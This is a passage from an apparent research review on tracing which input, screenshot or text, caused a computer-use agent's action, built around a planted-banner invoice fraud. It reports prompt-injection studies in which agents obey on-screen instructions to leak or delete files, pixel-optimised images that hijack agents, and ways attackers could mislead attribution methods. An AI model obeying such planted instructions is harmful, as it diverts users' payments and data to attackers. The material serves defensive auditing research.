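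The result depends on the choice of test as much as on the blur. On the MMCD benchmark, Qwen3-VL followed the image in 93% of conflicts and its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, in 7%. On another benchmark, CorrelationQA, both followed it about 20% of the time. When Pan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step on MMCD, Qwen3-VL followed the image in 38% of conflicts and Qwen2.5-VL in 79%. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so a preference measured on answers given without reasoning may not apply to them.

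### A cat labelled "DOG"

So far, "text" has mostly meant text input, but text can also be part of the image. In one test from *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a simple line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written over it. They asked each model to name the animal it saw, 50 times in English and 50 times in Chinese. Six models answered "dog" every time. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "cat" 12 times in English and never in Chinese.

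When a model was shown an image of a cat with the word "dog" in it and answered "dog", Zheng and colleagues presented this as text overriding the picture. But the word reached the model as pixels, so the image supplied both possible answers. A method that divides responsibility between image and text would correctly attribute "dog" to the image. To find out that the word was responsible, an experimenter would have to erase it and leave the cat.

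The result comes from one sparse drawing, and the models had to answer without written reasoning. A photograph of a cat might do better. Still, the drawing shows why "text wins" and "image wins" can both be true of the same answer. It also affects how to interpret the image preference that Lee, Yoon and Kim found. Their images contained only words, so the models' preference for words in a picture over words in a text isn't evidence that they would trust a photograph or a chart over a written claim.

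Auditors need a separate category for words inside an image, such as the attacker's banner on the invoice page. *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) treats such words as a separate security problem in radiology, where attackers can exploit a system that relies on text embedded in a scan.

### The easier answer to extract

Many of these results fit the idea that a model follows whichever input makes an answer easier to extract. A note that names a disease is easier to use than an X-ray, and a printed word is easier to use than a rough drawing of a cat. Blurring a picture makes it harder to use and sharply reduces its influence. When two passages are about equally legible, as in the experiment with text turned into images, details such as their order can determine which one the model follows.

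Deng and colleagues provide some direct support. They estimated a model's certainty about each input from the probability it gave to its own answer when it had only that input. Models tended to follow the image when they were certain about it and uncertain about the text, and to follow the text in the opposite case. When they were uncertain about both, they often gave an answer that neither input alone supported.

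Legibility doesn't explain every result. LLaVA-v1.6 7B favors text in both orders and on both datasets, and the 86-point difference between two generations of Qwen on MMCD is hard to attribute to legibility. Training must account for part of the preference. Still, the legibility account suggests that an auditor would do better to start by asking which input gave the answer most clearly than which modality usually wins.

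### Robots that follow the scene

In question-answering tests, text and image give conflicting answers to the same question, whereas an agent normally takes its task from the user's words and its facts from the screen. Robots provide direct evidence of what happens when an instruction conflicts with what a familiar scene suggests.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) placed three robot models in simulated scenes the models had been trained on, but instructed them to do a different task. In a separate test, they ran the models on their training tasks with the instruction removed.

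| Model | Did the old task instead | Did the new task | Did familiar tasks with no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 78.6% | 0.4% | 69.1% |
| π0 | 45.0% | 9.6% | 18.5% |
| π0.5 | 60.9% | 13.2% | 51.7% |

This seems to be the opposite of "blind faith in text". Much of it comes from training, because a robot can often guess the task from a familiar scene. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. Success without instructions fell to between 3% and 10% in one group of Fang and colleagues' familiar tasks, where the scene stayed the same and only the instruction identified the goal.

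Some of the failures on new tasks also reflect a lack of skill, because the models had little or no practice at those tasks in those scenes. To test whether the object from the old task was distracting the robots, Fang and colleagues removed it. Average success on one set of new tasks rose from 20% to 40%, so the object had caused some of the failures on tasks the robots could do.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded where six robot models first closed their grippers after the request was changed. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the place where the scene's original task would have taken them. The three models of the π family mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood during training, even though it was now somewhere else. The new request did change where the π models reached, but it sent the arm to a remembered location instead of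 to the object in view. Fang and colleagues measured which object the gripper touched. That measure can't reveal this kind of recall, so some failures in which the model seems to follow the scene instead of the instruction may have had a different cause.

π0.5 also shows how far attention and action can come apart. When Zhang and colleagues moved an object, the model's attention from the object's name followed it to the new place, reaching 6.4 times the average for the image. The arm reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 trials. By a stricter count, the figure was 29, and it rose to 64 when the researchers blocked the action module from reading the instruction directly. It fell to zero when they stopped the instruction from influencing how the model processed the image.

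The instruction therefore both helped the robot find the object and pulled it towards the wrong place. A leave-one-out test on the whole instruction would combine these two effects into one number. An attention map would highlight the right object, wrongly suggesting that the robot was about to pick it up.

### What carries over to computer-use agents

None of these experiments tested an agent on a desktop task, so their percentages don't apply directly to computer-use agents. The robot models were trained on a small number of repeated scenes, whereas a computer-use agent usually runs on a general model trained on a huge variety of pages. The agent might still have habits tied to familiar layouts, such as pressing the prominent button on a payment page, but the robot results can't show how common such habits are.

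Question-answering results apply best when an agent receives two conflicting versions of the same fact. The accessibility tree may contain one account number and the screenshot another, as in the web-page test with false HTML. The user may type a number that differs from the one on the invoice. An agent's earlier notes can also contradict the current screen, and the experiments with false sentences in a model's reasoning suggest that the agent will often follow the notes. In each case, which version the agent follows could depend on the model version, the size of the screenshot and the order of the inputs.

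An auditor can test whether a particular agent favors text or image. Suppose the tree gave 4471, the screenshot gave 9026, and the agent paid 9026. The auditor can swap the two numbers in the saved input and rerun the step several times. If the agent now pays 4471, it is following the screenshot. If it still pays 9026, something other than modality explains the choice, such as a saved payee or a number in its own notes. The auditor can then sharpen the screenshot or reorder the inputs to see how easily the preference changes.

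## Do attribution methods name the right cause when it is known?

Researchers can test an attribution method by building a case with a known cause and checking whether the method finds it. Swapping two account numbers in a saved input works as a test for the same reason, because the auditor knows which source contained each number. Other checks are indirect. A heat map that highlights a banner looks convincing whether or not the banner caused the payment, and two methods that agree may share a flaw.

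### Classifiers that use only one input

Hasić and colleagues controlled the cause through training. They paired pictures of handwritten digits with text records that each contained a number, choosing the digit and the number independently. They built two classifiers on Gemma 3 4B, a small vision-language model from Google. One learned to report the digit in the picture, with 95.4% accuracy, and the other learned to report the number in the text, with 100% accuracy. Because the other input was useless for each task, the correct attribution was known.

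They ran seven methods on 100 inputs per classifier, with three random seeds, and counted how often each method ranked the right modality first. Among these methods, Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by the output's sensitivity to it, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs. EAGLE searches for evidence that is sufficient and necessary for the answer, and MultiViz combines several measures of importance.

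| Method | Right, image-dependent classifier | Right, text-dependent classifier | Average image share, image-dependent | Average image share, text-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 94.3% | 12.0% | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% | 63.1% | 51.6% |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% | 45.0% | 35.4% |
| EAGLE | 67.7% | 93.7% | 55.9% | 30.7% |
| MultiViz | 57.3% | 100% | 51.7% | 26.5% |
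| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% | 91.2% | 2.0% |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | 100% | 100% | 87.7% | 4.8% |

A method that always answered "image" would score 100% on the image-dependent classifier and 0% on the text-dependent one, for an average of 50%. Input×Gradient averages 53%. It would seem excellent if tested only on the image-dependent classifier, as would MM-SHAP if tested only on the text-dependent one.

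A biased method's less common result can still be informative. If half of an auditor's cases depend on the image and half on the text, about 62% of KernelSHAP's "image" results are right, compared with 99% of its "text" results. For MM-SHAP, 57% of "text" results and 90% of "image" results are right. An auditor can only weigh results this way if they know the method's bias.

On average, every method gave the image a larger share for the image-dependent classifier than for the text-dependent one, so part of the problem is treating 50% as the dividing line. As another remedy, an auditor could compare the image's share for a decision with its shares in cases where the cause is known, using the same model. The averages don't show how well this would work for single decisions, because the shares for individual inputs may overlap.

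The two perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because both methods replace a whole modality at once. If a classifier ignores the text, replacing the text changes almost nothing, so the text's share has to be small. Hasić and colleagues also gradually erased one input and found that its share fell to zero, but a share of zero at full erasure follows from the formula. Separating two causes that both matter would be a harder test.

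### Planted shortcuts

An agent misled by a banner may otherwise behave normally. Hasić et al. came closer to this situation by planting shortcuts in a small part of the training data. A tiny mark in the corner of the picture indicated the digit 0 in 2% of examples, and a line of text revealed the digit in another 2%. In a set of chest X-rays with written reports, a hospital's mark on the image indicated an abnormal result in 6% of cases.

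The researchers then showed the classifiers inputs in which the shortcut contradicted the rest of the evidence, and kept those where the classifier followed the shortcut. They flagged a decision if its balance of image, text and interaction was unusual for that classifier. A 10% threshold flags decisions about as unusual as the most unusual tenth of the reference inputs.

| Data and planted shortcut | Flagged at 5% | Flagged at 10% | Flagged at 20% |
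|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, none | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Digits, mark in the image | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, line in the text | 61.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| X-rays, none | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| X-rays, mark in the image | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |

At the 10% threshold, the method missed about a quarter of the text shortcuts, even though these shifted the average shares almost as much as the image shortcuts did. These percentages come from very few inputs, at most 15 of each type for the digits and 10 for the X-rays. With zero false alarms among 15 inputs, the true rate could still be as high as 18%, far above the roughly 1 in 10,000 needed for screening every action. At 45 to 71 seconds per input, checking a million actions would take one GPU roughly 520 to 820 days.

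InterSHAP matched Counterfactual Modality Attribution at separating shortcut cases from normal ones, while MM-SHAP did worse than chance on both datasets. Counterfactual Modality Attribution was clearly better at locating the shortcut. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap, its edits scored 0.97 against the planted mark on the digits and 0.84 on the X-rays. The best scores from other methods were 0.56 and 0.15.

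### Finding planted passages in a long text

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, tested methods on injected content, though only in text. They took long documents, such as collections of Wikipedia passages averaging about 11,000 words, and planted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places. They then divided each document into passages of 100 words and had each method name the five passages most responsible for the answer. Precision is the share of named passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method named. With Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia documents, the results were:

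| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 6% | 4% | 8.8 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 22% | 17% | 2.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 13% | 192.1 |
| Shapley values, five random orders | 68% | 55% | 455.9 |
| ContextCite | 72% | 60% | 410.7 |
| Each passage on its own | 94% | 77% | 4.2 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 403.7 |

ContextCite removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the results. Leave-one-out did badly because the document contained five copies of the instruction, the same problem it had with the duplicate banners.

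Giving the model each passage on its own worked as well as TracLLM here, in about a hundredth of the time. But when the attack needed two passages together, it found only 14% of the planted passages in a test with GPT-4o mini, while TracLLM found 95%. An auditor could therefore try single passages first and use a slower method if none of them produces the action.

To avoid calculating a Shapley value for every passage, TracLLM divides the document into a few large groups and calculates one for each group. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats until only single passages remain. To calculate the values, it adds the groups in random orders and averages only the largest fifth of each group's contributions, because a passage that matters only in combination with others adds nothing in many of the orders. Finally, it also scores passages by leave-one-out and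 on their own, and keeps each passage's highest score from the three methods. Ordinary Shapley values, calculated with 20 random orders, were about as accurate but took 1,876 seconds per answer.

Removing the passages TracLLM identified also stopped most attacks. With three planted copies, the share of attempts that produced the attacker's answer fell from 77% to 3% on the Wikipedia documents. *AttnTrace* (2025), a later method that uses attention weights, reduced it from 77% to 1% on the same collection. Its precision was 69% and its recall was 93%. Attention can evidently help find injected passages, despite the problems with treating raw attention maps as measures of influence.

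TracLLM always returns the chosen number of passages, even if the model just made a mistake. The forensic tests start from answers that planted text was supposed to cause, so they can't show how often TracLLM would wrongly identify a passage as the cause when there was no attack.

### Asking the model where the answer came from

Wang, Zou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a stronger model, to cite the passages behind an answer. It did much better than Llama, with 74% precision on the Wikipedia documents. When the planted passages contained false facts rather than instructions, its precision reached 88% on one dataset, about the same as TracLLM's. But an attacker can use the planted passages to influence what the model cites. When they included text meant to discourage citation, precision on that dataset fell to 50%.

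Self-reports did surprisingly well in a test without attackers. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) used 55 questions about driving scenes filmed by six cameras. The researchers divided the cameras into two groups of three, and only one group contained the evidence for each answer. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, stated what they would have answered from each group alone. The researchers also reran the models with each group alone and checked which group reproduced the original answer.

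When a self-report named a single group, that group was correct in 97.3% of cases, compared with 86.9% for the reruns. The reruns showed that either group was enough in 59.3% of cases, compared with 41.3% for the self-reports. A rerun is less informative because a model can sometimes guess the same answer from the wrong cameras.

This result gives only limited support to self-reports, because the annotations show where the evidence was, not what the model used. A model might work out from the question that the rear cameras matter and name them even if it guessed the answer. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that a report can name the right group even when the answer didn't depend on that group.

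The same models were poor at predicting their own behaviour. When they had only a film's poster or only its plot summary, they rarely predicted that the missing input would change the genres they had chosen. The median predicted rate of change was 9.6%, but restoring the input changed 70.1% of answers. The actual rate was higher than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and equal to it in the other two.

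### When the yardstick is another method

In many evaluations the true cause is unknown, so researchers compare an attribution with a person's judgement or with the effect of hiding part of the input. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes both comparisons. Its method traces each sentence of an answer to passages of text, whole images or individual seconds of audio or video. It adds up the attention each piece receives in the last third of the model's layers while the model writes the sentence. This needs no extra runs of the model, whereas leave-one-out needs 16 to 41 per question.

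Yan and colleagues checked the results by hiding the highest-ranked pieces and measuring how much less likely the model's own answer became, compared with hiding the same number of random pieces. On Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, OmniTrace had 96% of leave-one-out's effect for video, 77% for audio and 95% for documents with images. On MiniCPM-o 4.5, it had only about a quarter of leave-one-out's effect for documents. Training the weights of the attention heads on that model raised this to 96%, so an untrained version can work on one model and fail on another.

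However, a method can do better than leave-one-out. On MiniCPM-o 4.5's video questions, the trained version had 1.8 times the effect of leave-one-out. Neighbouring seconds of video often show much the same thing, so removing just one may have little effect, as with duplicate banners.

Human judgement can also be misleading. For documents, OmniTrace agreed with human-marked evidence better than leave-one-out did (0.83 against 0.72, where 0.5 is chance), although the content that leave-one-out picked had a larger effect on the model's answers. People mark what supports an answer, but the model may have used something else. Human judges could therefore approve of a method that highlights the invoice even when the agent took the account number from the banner.

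OmniTrace also tends to give larger pieces higher scores. The correlation between its score and a piece's size was 0.51, compared with 0.09 for leave-one-out. This is a concern for agents because a screenshot usually contains far more tokens than the user's request.

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an attribution can be used to correct a wrong answer. The method looks for a small set of image regions behind the error, then masks the image based on those regions. This corrected 94.44% of cases with one model and 96.00% with another. The test uses yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, so any mask that flips a wrong answer also corrects it. The results show that the masks can change the answer, but not that they identify what caused the original answer.

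### Sound and picture

*How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why attribution scores can disagree with the effects of hiding an input. For models that describe videos with sound, it traces the score for each word back through the model and divides it into contributions from video, audio, the prompt and the words already written, plus a remainder that belongs to no source. The parts add up to the original score with an average error of 0.11%. This shows that the arithmetic works, but not that the division credits the right sources.

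They compared these contributions with the effect of replacing the sound with silence or the picture with black frames. If the audio had contributed positively to a word, for instance, silencing it should make the word less likely. For video, the change went in the predicted direction for 88% to 94% of words in six of the nine models and 59% to 77% in the other three. For audio, it did so for 81% to 91% of words in three models but only 43% to 44% in the two MiniCPM-o models.

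Some disagreements between the attribution method and the removal test occur because one modality compensates for the other. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, silencing the audio reduced the audio's contribution to words for the source of a sound, such as "baby", by an average of 0.66. The video's contribution rose by 0.69, so the total barely changed. Testing the audio's effect both with and without the video raised agreement on audio for this model from 48% to 95%. An auditor who tested the audio only with the video present would have mistaken a weakness of the removal test for an error in the attribution method.

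Silence is also not a neutral replacement for sound in every model. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, removing both sound and picture raised the words' median score from 106.75 to 129.38, even though the model no longer had the evidence for them. The blank screens discussed earlier raise the same concern.

Cascone and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They swapped the soundtracks within 25 pairs of video clips, so that a clip might show one event and play the sound of another. If the model mentioned an event it could only hear, the word had to come from the audio. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the method attributed an average of 5.90 to the audio and 0.00 to the video for such words. For words naming the event on screen, it attributed 0.19 to the audio and 8.32 to the video. All six models that mentioned enough heard events showed the right pattern on average. The other three mentioned only two or three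 each, so the test provides little evidence about them.

The researchers also tried other methods on three of the models. When they removed an input, two established ways of tracing scores back through a model did about as well as the researchers' own method. A gradient method similar to the one in Hasić and colleagues' test matched the direction of the effect about as often as expected by chance, or less often. Gradient methods have done badly on digits, long documents and sound, which is a good reason not to use them alone in an audit.

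### What these tests leave out

None of these tests covers the invoice case. Most involve a single answer, whereas an agent may read an account number at one step and use it several steps later. The closest test ran TracLLM on a healthcare agent with planted entries in its memory. TracLLM found 98% to 100% of the planted entries, and removing what it found cut the attack success rate from 74–93% to at most 7%. But the memory was text, and TracLLM examined a single input from which the agent planned its actions.

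The tests also treat each passage, camera group or soundtrack as a separate input. Even OmniTrace, which handles images, scores each image as a whole, so it would give the invoice and the banner in a screenshot a single combined score.

The tests also largely leave out attackers who know the attribution method. AttriGuard was tested against an adaptive attacker, but that test measured whether attacks got through, not whether the defence named the right source. Wang, Zou and colleagues offer a proof that TracLLM will find the responsible passages if it returns at least as many passages as are responsible, and if the answer appears either whenever any one of them is present or only when all of them are. A real attack might mix these patterns, such as one passage that works alone and two others that work only together.

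There is little evidence on closed frontier models. The camera study tested self-reports from two of them, and TracLLM's trials included GPT-4o mini. In Hasić and colleagues' skin-disease trial on a commercial model, the share attributed to the text rose from 29.8% for the shortest descriptions to 52.7% for the longest. That increase is plausible, but the correct shares are unknown. OmniTrace can't run on a closed model without access to its attention weights.

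### A test closer to an audit

The exchanged soundtracks suggest a better test, in which each source supports a different answer. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to image, text and prior knowledge. In one example, the picture shows a drone with eight propellers, the text mentions six, and a typical drone has four, so the model's answer indicates which source it followed. The benchmark uses an item only if the model answers correctly when all the sources agree and gives the usual answer when it has no picture.

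Across 11 open models, 18.2% to 52.1% of answers matched prior knowledge, and 1.8% to 39.6% matched the misleading text. A test that considered only image and text would have misclassified many of these errors. However, the prior-knowledge answer is always option A when the sources conflict, so a model that tends to choose A would appear to rely on prior knowledge.

An agent version could put a different account number in the invoice, the banner, the accessibility tree and the agent's notes from an earlier task. The payment would usually show which source the agent used. Researchers would rotate the numbers among the sources so that a preference for certain digits couldn't affect the result. They would also change the number in the apparent source and rerun the task several times, accepting a case only if the payment changed to match.

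The test would need cases with different right answers:

| What happened | Right attribution for the account number |
|---|---|
| The agent paid the number on the invoice | Invoice |
| The agent paid a number found only in the banner | Banner |
| The screenshot and accessibility tree contained the same false number | Either copy |
| Two planted texts worked only together | Both texts |
| The agent used a number from an earlier task | Its memory |
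| The agent misread a digit on the invoice | The agent's own error |

In some runs, the agent should read the number several steps before it pays, so that the original screenshot is no longer in its input when it does. The method would have to identify that earlier step as well as the source. Each method should get only the access its users would have, so a method meant for outside auditors would run on closed models without using their internal states.

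Tests should include attackers who know which method is in use and try both to divert the payment and to make the method name the wrong cause. For example, a banner might repeat wording from the invoice so that the method names the invoice. Researchers should report results separately for each true cause, since an overall average could hide the fact that a method nearly always names the screenshot.

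The test also needs many harmful mistakes that no attacker caused. If a method attributed none of 300 such mistakes to a third party, the researchers could be 95% confident that its false-positive rate was below about 1%.

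## Can a planted instruction on a screen be told from legitimate content?

A screenshot can combine a bank's buttons, a supplier's invoice and an attacker's banner in one tool result, with no label showing who supplied each part. Defences that rewrite or remove separate pieces of text are therefore hard to apply to screenshots.

Anthropic's test results suggest that planted instructions are harder for agents to resist on a screen than in a coding environment. VentureBeat reported the figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model. All 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time.

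Planted instructions may be harder to detect on a screen than in coding tasks. Many of Anthropic's products run "probes", which inspect tool results and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares several models with and without probes. For Opus 4.8, the probes cut the share of injection attempts that succeeded from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding tasks, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% in computer use. For Sonnet 5, they cut it by about 70% in coding and 35% in computer use. This is weak evidence, because Mythos 5 showed the opposite pattern and the two settings used different scenarios.

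### Helpful signs and misleading ones

An agent can't ignore every instruction on a screen, because some are legitimate. Chang and colleagues, who described the three "TURN RIGHT" signs, call the difficulty of telling these from planted ones "trust boundary confusion". An agent that reads signs lacks the trust boundary that separates the user's commands from outside data in ordinary software.

The study tested seven models in two roles. An image-editing agent received requests such as turning someone's hair pink. The picture contained either a helpful sign, such as a copyright notice forbidding changes, or a misleading one that ordered a different edit. A household robot agent might see a note that the microwave was out of order, or one telling it to throw away a credit card that the user wanted put on a shelf. The main tests used 250 editing cases and 100 robot cases.

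Most of the models could read the signs, with detection rates above 80%. Chang and colleagues counted a sign as followed if the agent's plan was closer to the sign's instruction than to the user's request. The table gives the average rates without a defence, with a step that lists all the text in the picture, and with a second step added to judge that text.

| Model | Misleading, no defence | Helpful, no defence | Misleading, text listed | Helpful, text listed | Misleading, listed and judged | Helpful, listed and judged |
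|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 2.4% | 70.7% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 21.3% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 29.1% | 28.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

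Without a defence, GPT-5 never followed a misleading sign, but it also ignored more than 96% of the helpful ones, so its score doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. A benchmark that contains only attacks can't show this for any model. GPT-4o and Gemini distinguished the two kinds of sign to some extent. Chang and colleagues write that most models were more susceptible to misleading signs than to helpful ones, but in these averages only Claude was.

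When the models had to read the picture more carefully by first listing its text, six of the seven followed misleading signs more often, and Gemini's rate rose from 5.5% to 36.0%. Some of the models' apparent resistance had come from making little use of the picture.

### What the judging step decides

In the full defence, the same model lists the text, uses rules written for the application to judge whether it is helpful or misleading, and then plans the action. If the text is judged helpful, the planning step receives the sign but not the user's request. If it is judged misleading, the planning step receives an instruction to ignore the sign. With this defence, six of the seven models followed at least 90% of helpful signs and at most 3.3% of misleading ones. In a test with GPT-4o, a simpler filter that removed every embedded instruction blocked all the signs, helpful and misleading.

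These are good results, but the auditor needs to know whether there was an attacker, and a correct verdict of "misleading" from the judging step doesn't establish that. Chang and colleagues define "helpful" and "misleading" by what happens if the agent obeys. By that definition, an honest billboard that points right is misleading to a car that should drive straight on, although nobody planted it to deceive the car.

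The attacker's banner in the invoice case would be a harder test than most of these signs, because a notice about new payment details is relevant to paying an invoice, whereas an order to crop a photo is irrelevant to changing someone's hair colour. A judge with sensible rules might accept the banner. Hiding the user's request after a "helpful" verdict would add another problem, because the agent needs both the request and the notice to make the right payment.

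In one of their case studies, a drone had to choose a safe roof to land on, and an attacker had put the words "Safe to land" on a roof with people on it. The defended agent rejected the words because it could see the people. An agent could make a similar check on the invoice screen, where the invoice and the banner show different bank accounts. But a supplier that really had changed banks might send an old invoice with a correction, and the screen would contain the same contradiction. To tell the two cases apart, the agent would need information from outside the screen, such as a phone call to the supplier.

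The defence also works less well when the misleading content isn't words. With pixel patterns optimised against Qwen2.5-VL, undefended agents followed the misleading goal in 94.2% of cases, and the full defence reduced that rate to 56.2%. JPEG compression reduced the rate to 3.6%, but agents then followed equally optimised helpful patterns only 2.3% of the time.

### Instructions that fit the page

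*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested 306 attacks on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a chat service and an email service. Each case combines a harmless task with a visible planted instruction, such as one to leak or delete a file. Three language models judged from the record of each run whether the agent attempted the attacker's task and whether it completed it. Their majority verdict matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completion.

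The table shows how often agents completed the attacker's task. The computer-use agents had full access to the machine and worked from screenshots, while the browser-use agents could also read the page's HTML.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Chat | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
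| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser use | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

Sonnet 3.5 resisted every planted instruction on the news site but obeyed about half the time in chat. On the news site, the instruction appeared in a pop-up while the agent was summarising the day's news. Cao and colleagues suggest that it looked out of place there and that the task gave the agent no reason to touch local files. In chat, it is normal for a message to ask for something. Sonnet 3.5 explicitly recognised the attack in 66.5% of the news cases, but on the email service both Sonnet models did so in fewer than 16% of cases.

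The user's task also affects how often an agent attempts the attacker's task. On the email service, the agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked for replies to emails, but in only 16.67% when the user had asked for summaries. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so the planted request seems more plausible.

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP!*, found a similar effect with text injections on copies of six popular sites. When an injection referred to the user's task, the average attack success rate across six models rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. The samples are small, but the results agree with those for AttriGuard, where the attacks that got through resembled something the task might have involved. Attacks therefore tend to succeed most often when the planted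 instruction is hardest to recognise.

Many attempts in VPI-Bench were also left incomplete. On the news site, a browser agent using GPT-4o attempted the attacker's task in 94.7% of cases but completed it in 49.1%. An auditor who examined only completed attacks would miss nearly half of the runs in which the agent had begun to follow the attacker's instructions.

### A picture with nothing to read

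A planted instruction can work without words. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed a visible picture with no readable instruction on web pages and optimised its pixels to make a particular model produce a particular command. They combined 15 harmful goals, two web pages and four harmless user tasks into 120 cases, and ran all 120 on each of five open models, for a total of 600.

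They measured success at three points:

- **Text:** the model's output contains the attacker's whole command (84.5% of cases).
- **Action:** the software that turns the model's output into clicks and typing recognises the attacker's intended action (47.0%).
- **Effect:** a check of the computer confirms the change the attacker wanted, such as a copied file or a stopped service (20.3%).

| Model | Text | Action | Effect |
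|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis 7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA 8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

UI-TARS would be the most vulnerable model by the first measure and the safest by the last. It did well on the last measure because it often clicked in the wrong place or repeated actions. Part of the overall drop from 84.5% to 47.0% probably also comes from a change of setting. Liu and colleagues describe the first measure as offline, and on a live page, cropping and compression can weaken the pattern.

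An auditor who opens the saved screenshot after such an attack sees an ordinary page with a picture on it. The page contains no readable instruction that the auditor could compare with the action or that the agent could quote in its reasoning, so the auditor would probably conclude that the model made a mistake. In one successful run, the agent copied a file for the attacker and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for, so even the final result could look normal.

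Removal still works in this situation because it doesn't require the auditor to understand the picture. When Liu and colleagues used harmless pictures of the same size, the attacker's command did not appear. The optimised picture produced the command in 11 of 12 trials in its original position, but in none of 96 trials across eight other positions.

A banner with legible words should usually work wherever it is on the screen, so if an action disappears when someone moves a picture slightly, an optimised pattern in the picture is a plausible explanation. But because of that sensitivity, a rerun with a recompressed or slightly shifted screenshot could fail to reproduce the action even if the picture caused it. This is another reason to save the exact image the model received.

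These attackers had access to the model they attacked. In tests by Chang and colleagues, patterns optimised on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded at most 14.2% of the time with misleading goals on InternVL3 and at most 1.3% on GPT-4o. An optimised pattern is therefore a more likely explanation for an incident with an open model than with a closed one.

### Noticing an instruction without obeying it

As the polygon tests showed, a model can mention a cue without following it. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) scored whether a model noticed a planted instruction separately from whether it acted on it. Their images contain an instruction that vision-language models usually miss at full size but often read after software shrinks the image. The researchers don't claim that the instruction is invisible to people.

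They placed each image on a web page with ordinary buttons and others that an attacker controlled. The rates below correspond to 300 cases per agent:

| Agent and images | Reported the hidden instruction | Took a harmful action | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, baseline images | 37.33% | 2.33% | 2.33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, optimised images | 67.67% | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| GPT-4o, baseline images | 12.67% | 1.67% | 1.00% |
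| GPT-4o, optimised images | 30.33% | 3.67% | 3.67% |

With the optimised images, Gemini reported the hidden instruction in 203 cases and took a harmful action in 12 of them. Searching the agent's logs for mentions of planted text would therefore return about 17 cases for each one with a harmful action.

An auditor usually starts from a harmful action, and all 12 of Gemini's harmful actions came with a mention of the instruction. That doesn't prove the instruction caused them. Gemini's harmful actions rose from 7 with the baseline images to 12 with the optimised ones, and GPT-4o's rose from 5 to 11, but either increase could be due to chance. Agents also reported hidden instructions in the baseline images, so the baseline isn't free of injections. To find out how many of the 12 actions the instruction caused, researchers would need to test Gemini on the same pages with no instruction in the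 image.

GPT-4o took five harmful actions with the baseline images, and in two of them it did not mention the planted instruction. The agent may have read the instruction without saying so, or it may have clicked an attacker's button for some other reason. Rerunning those two cases without the instruction would help distinguish these explanations.

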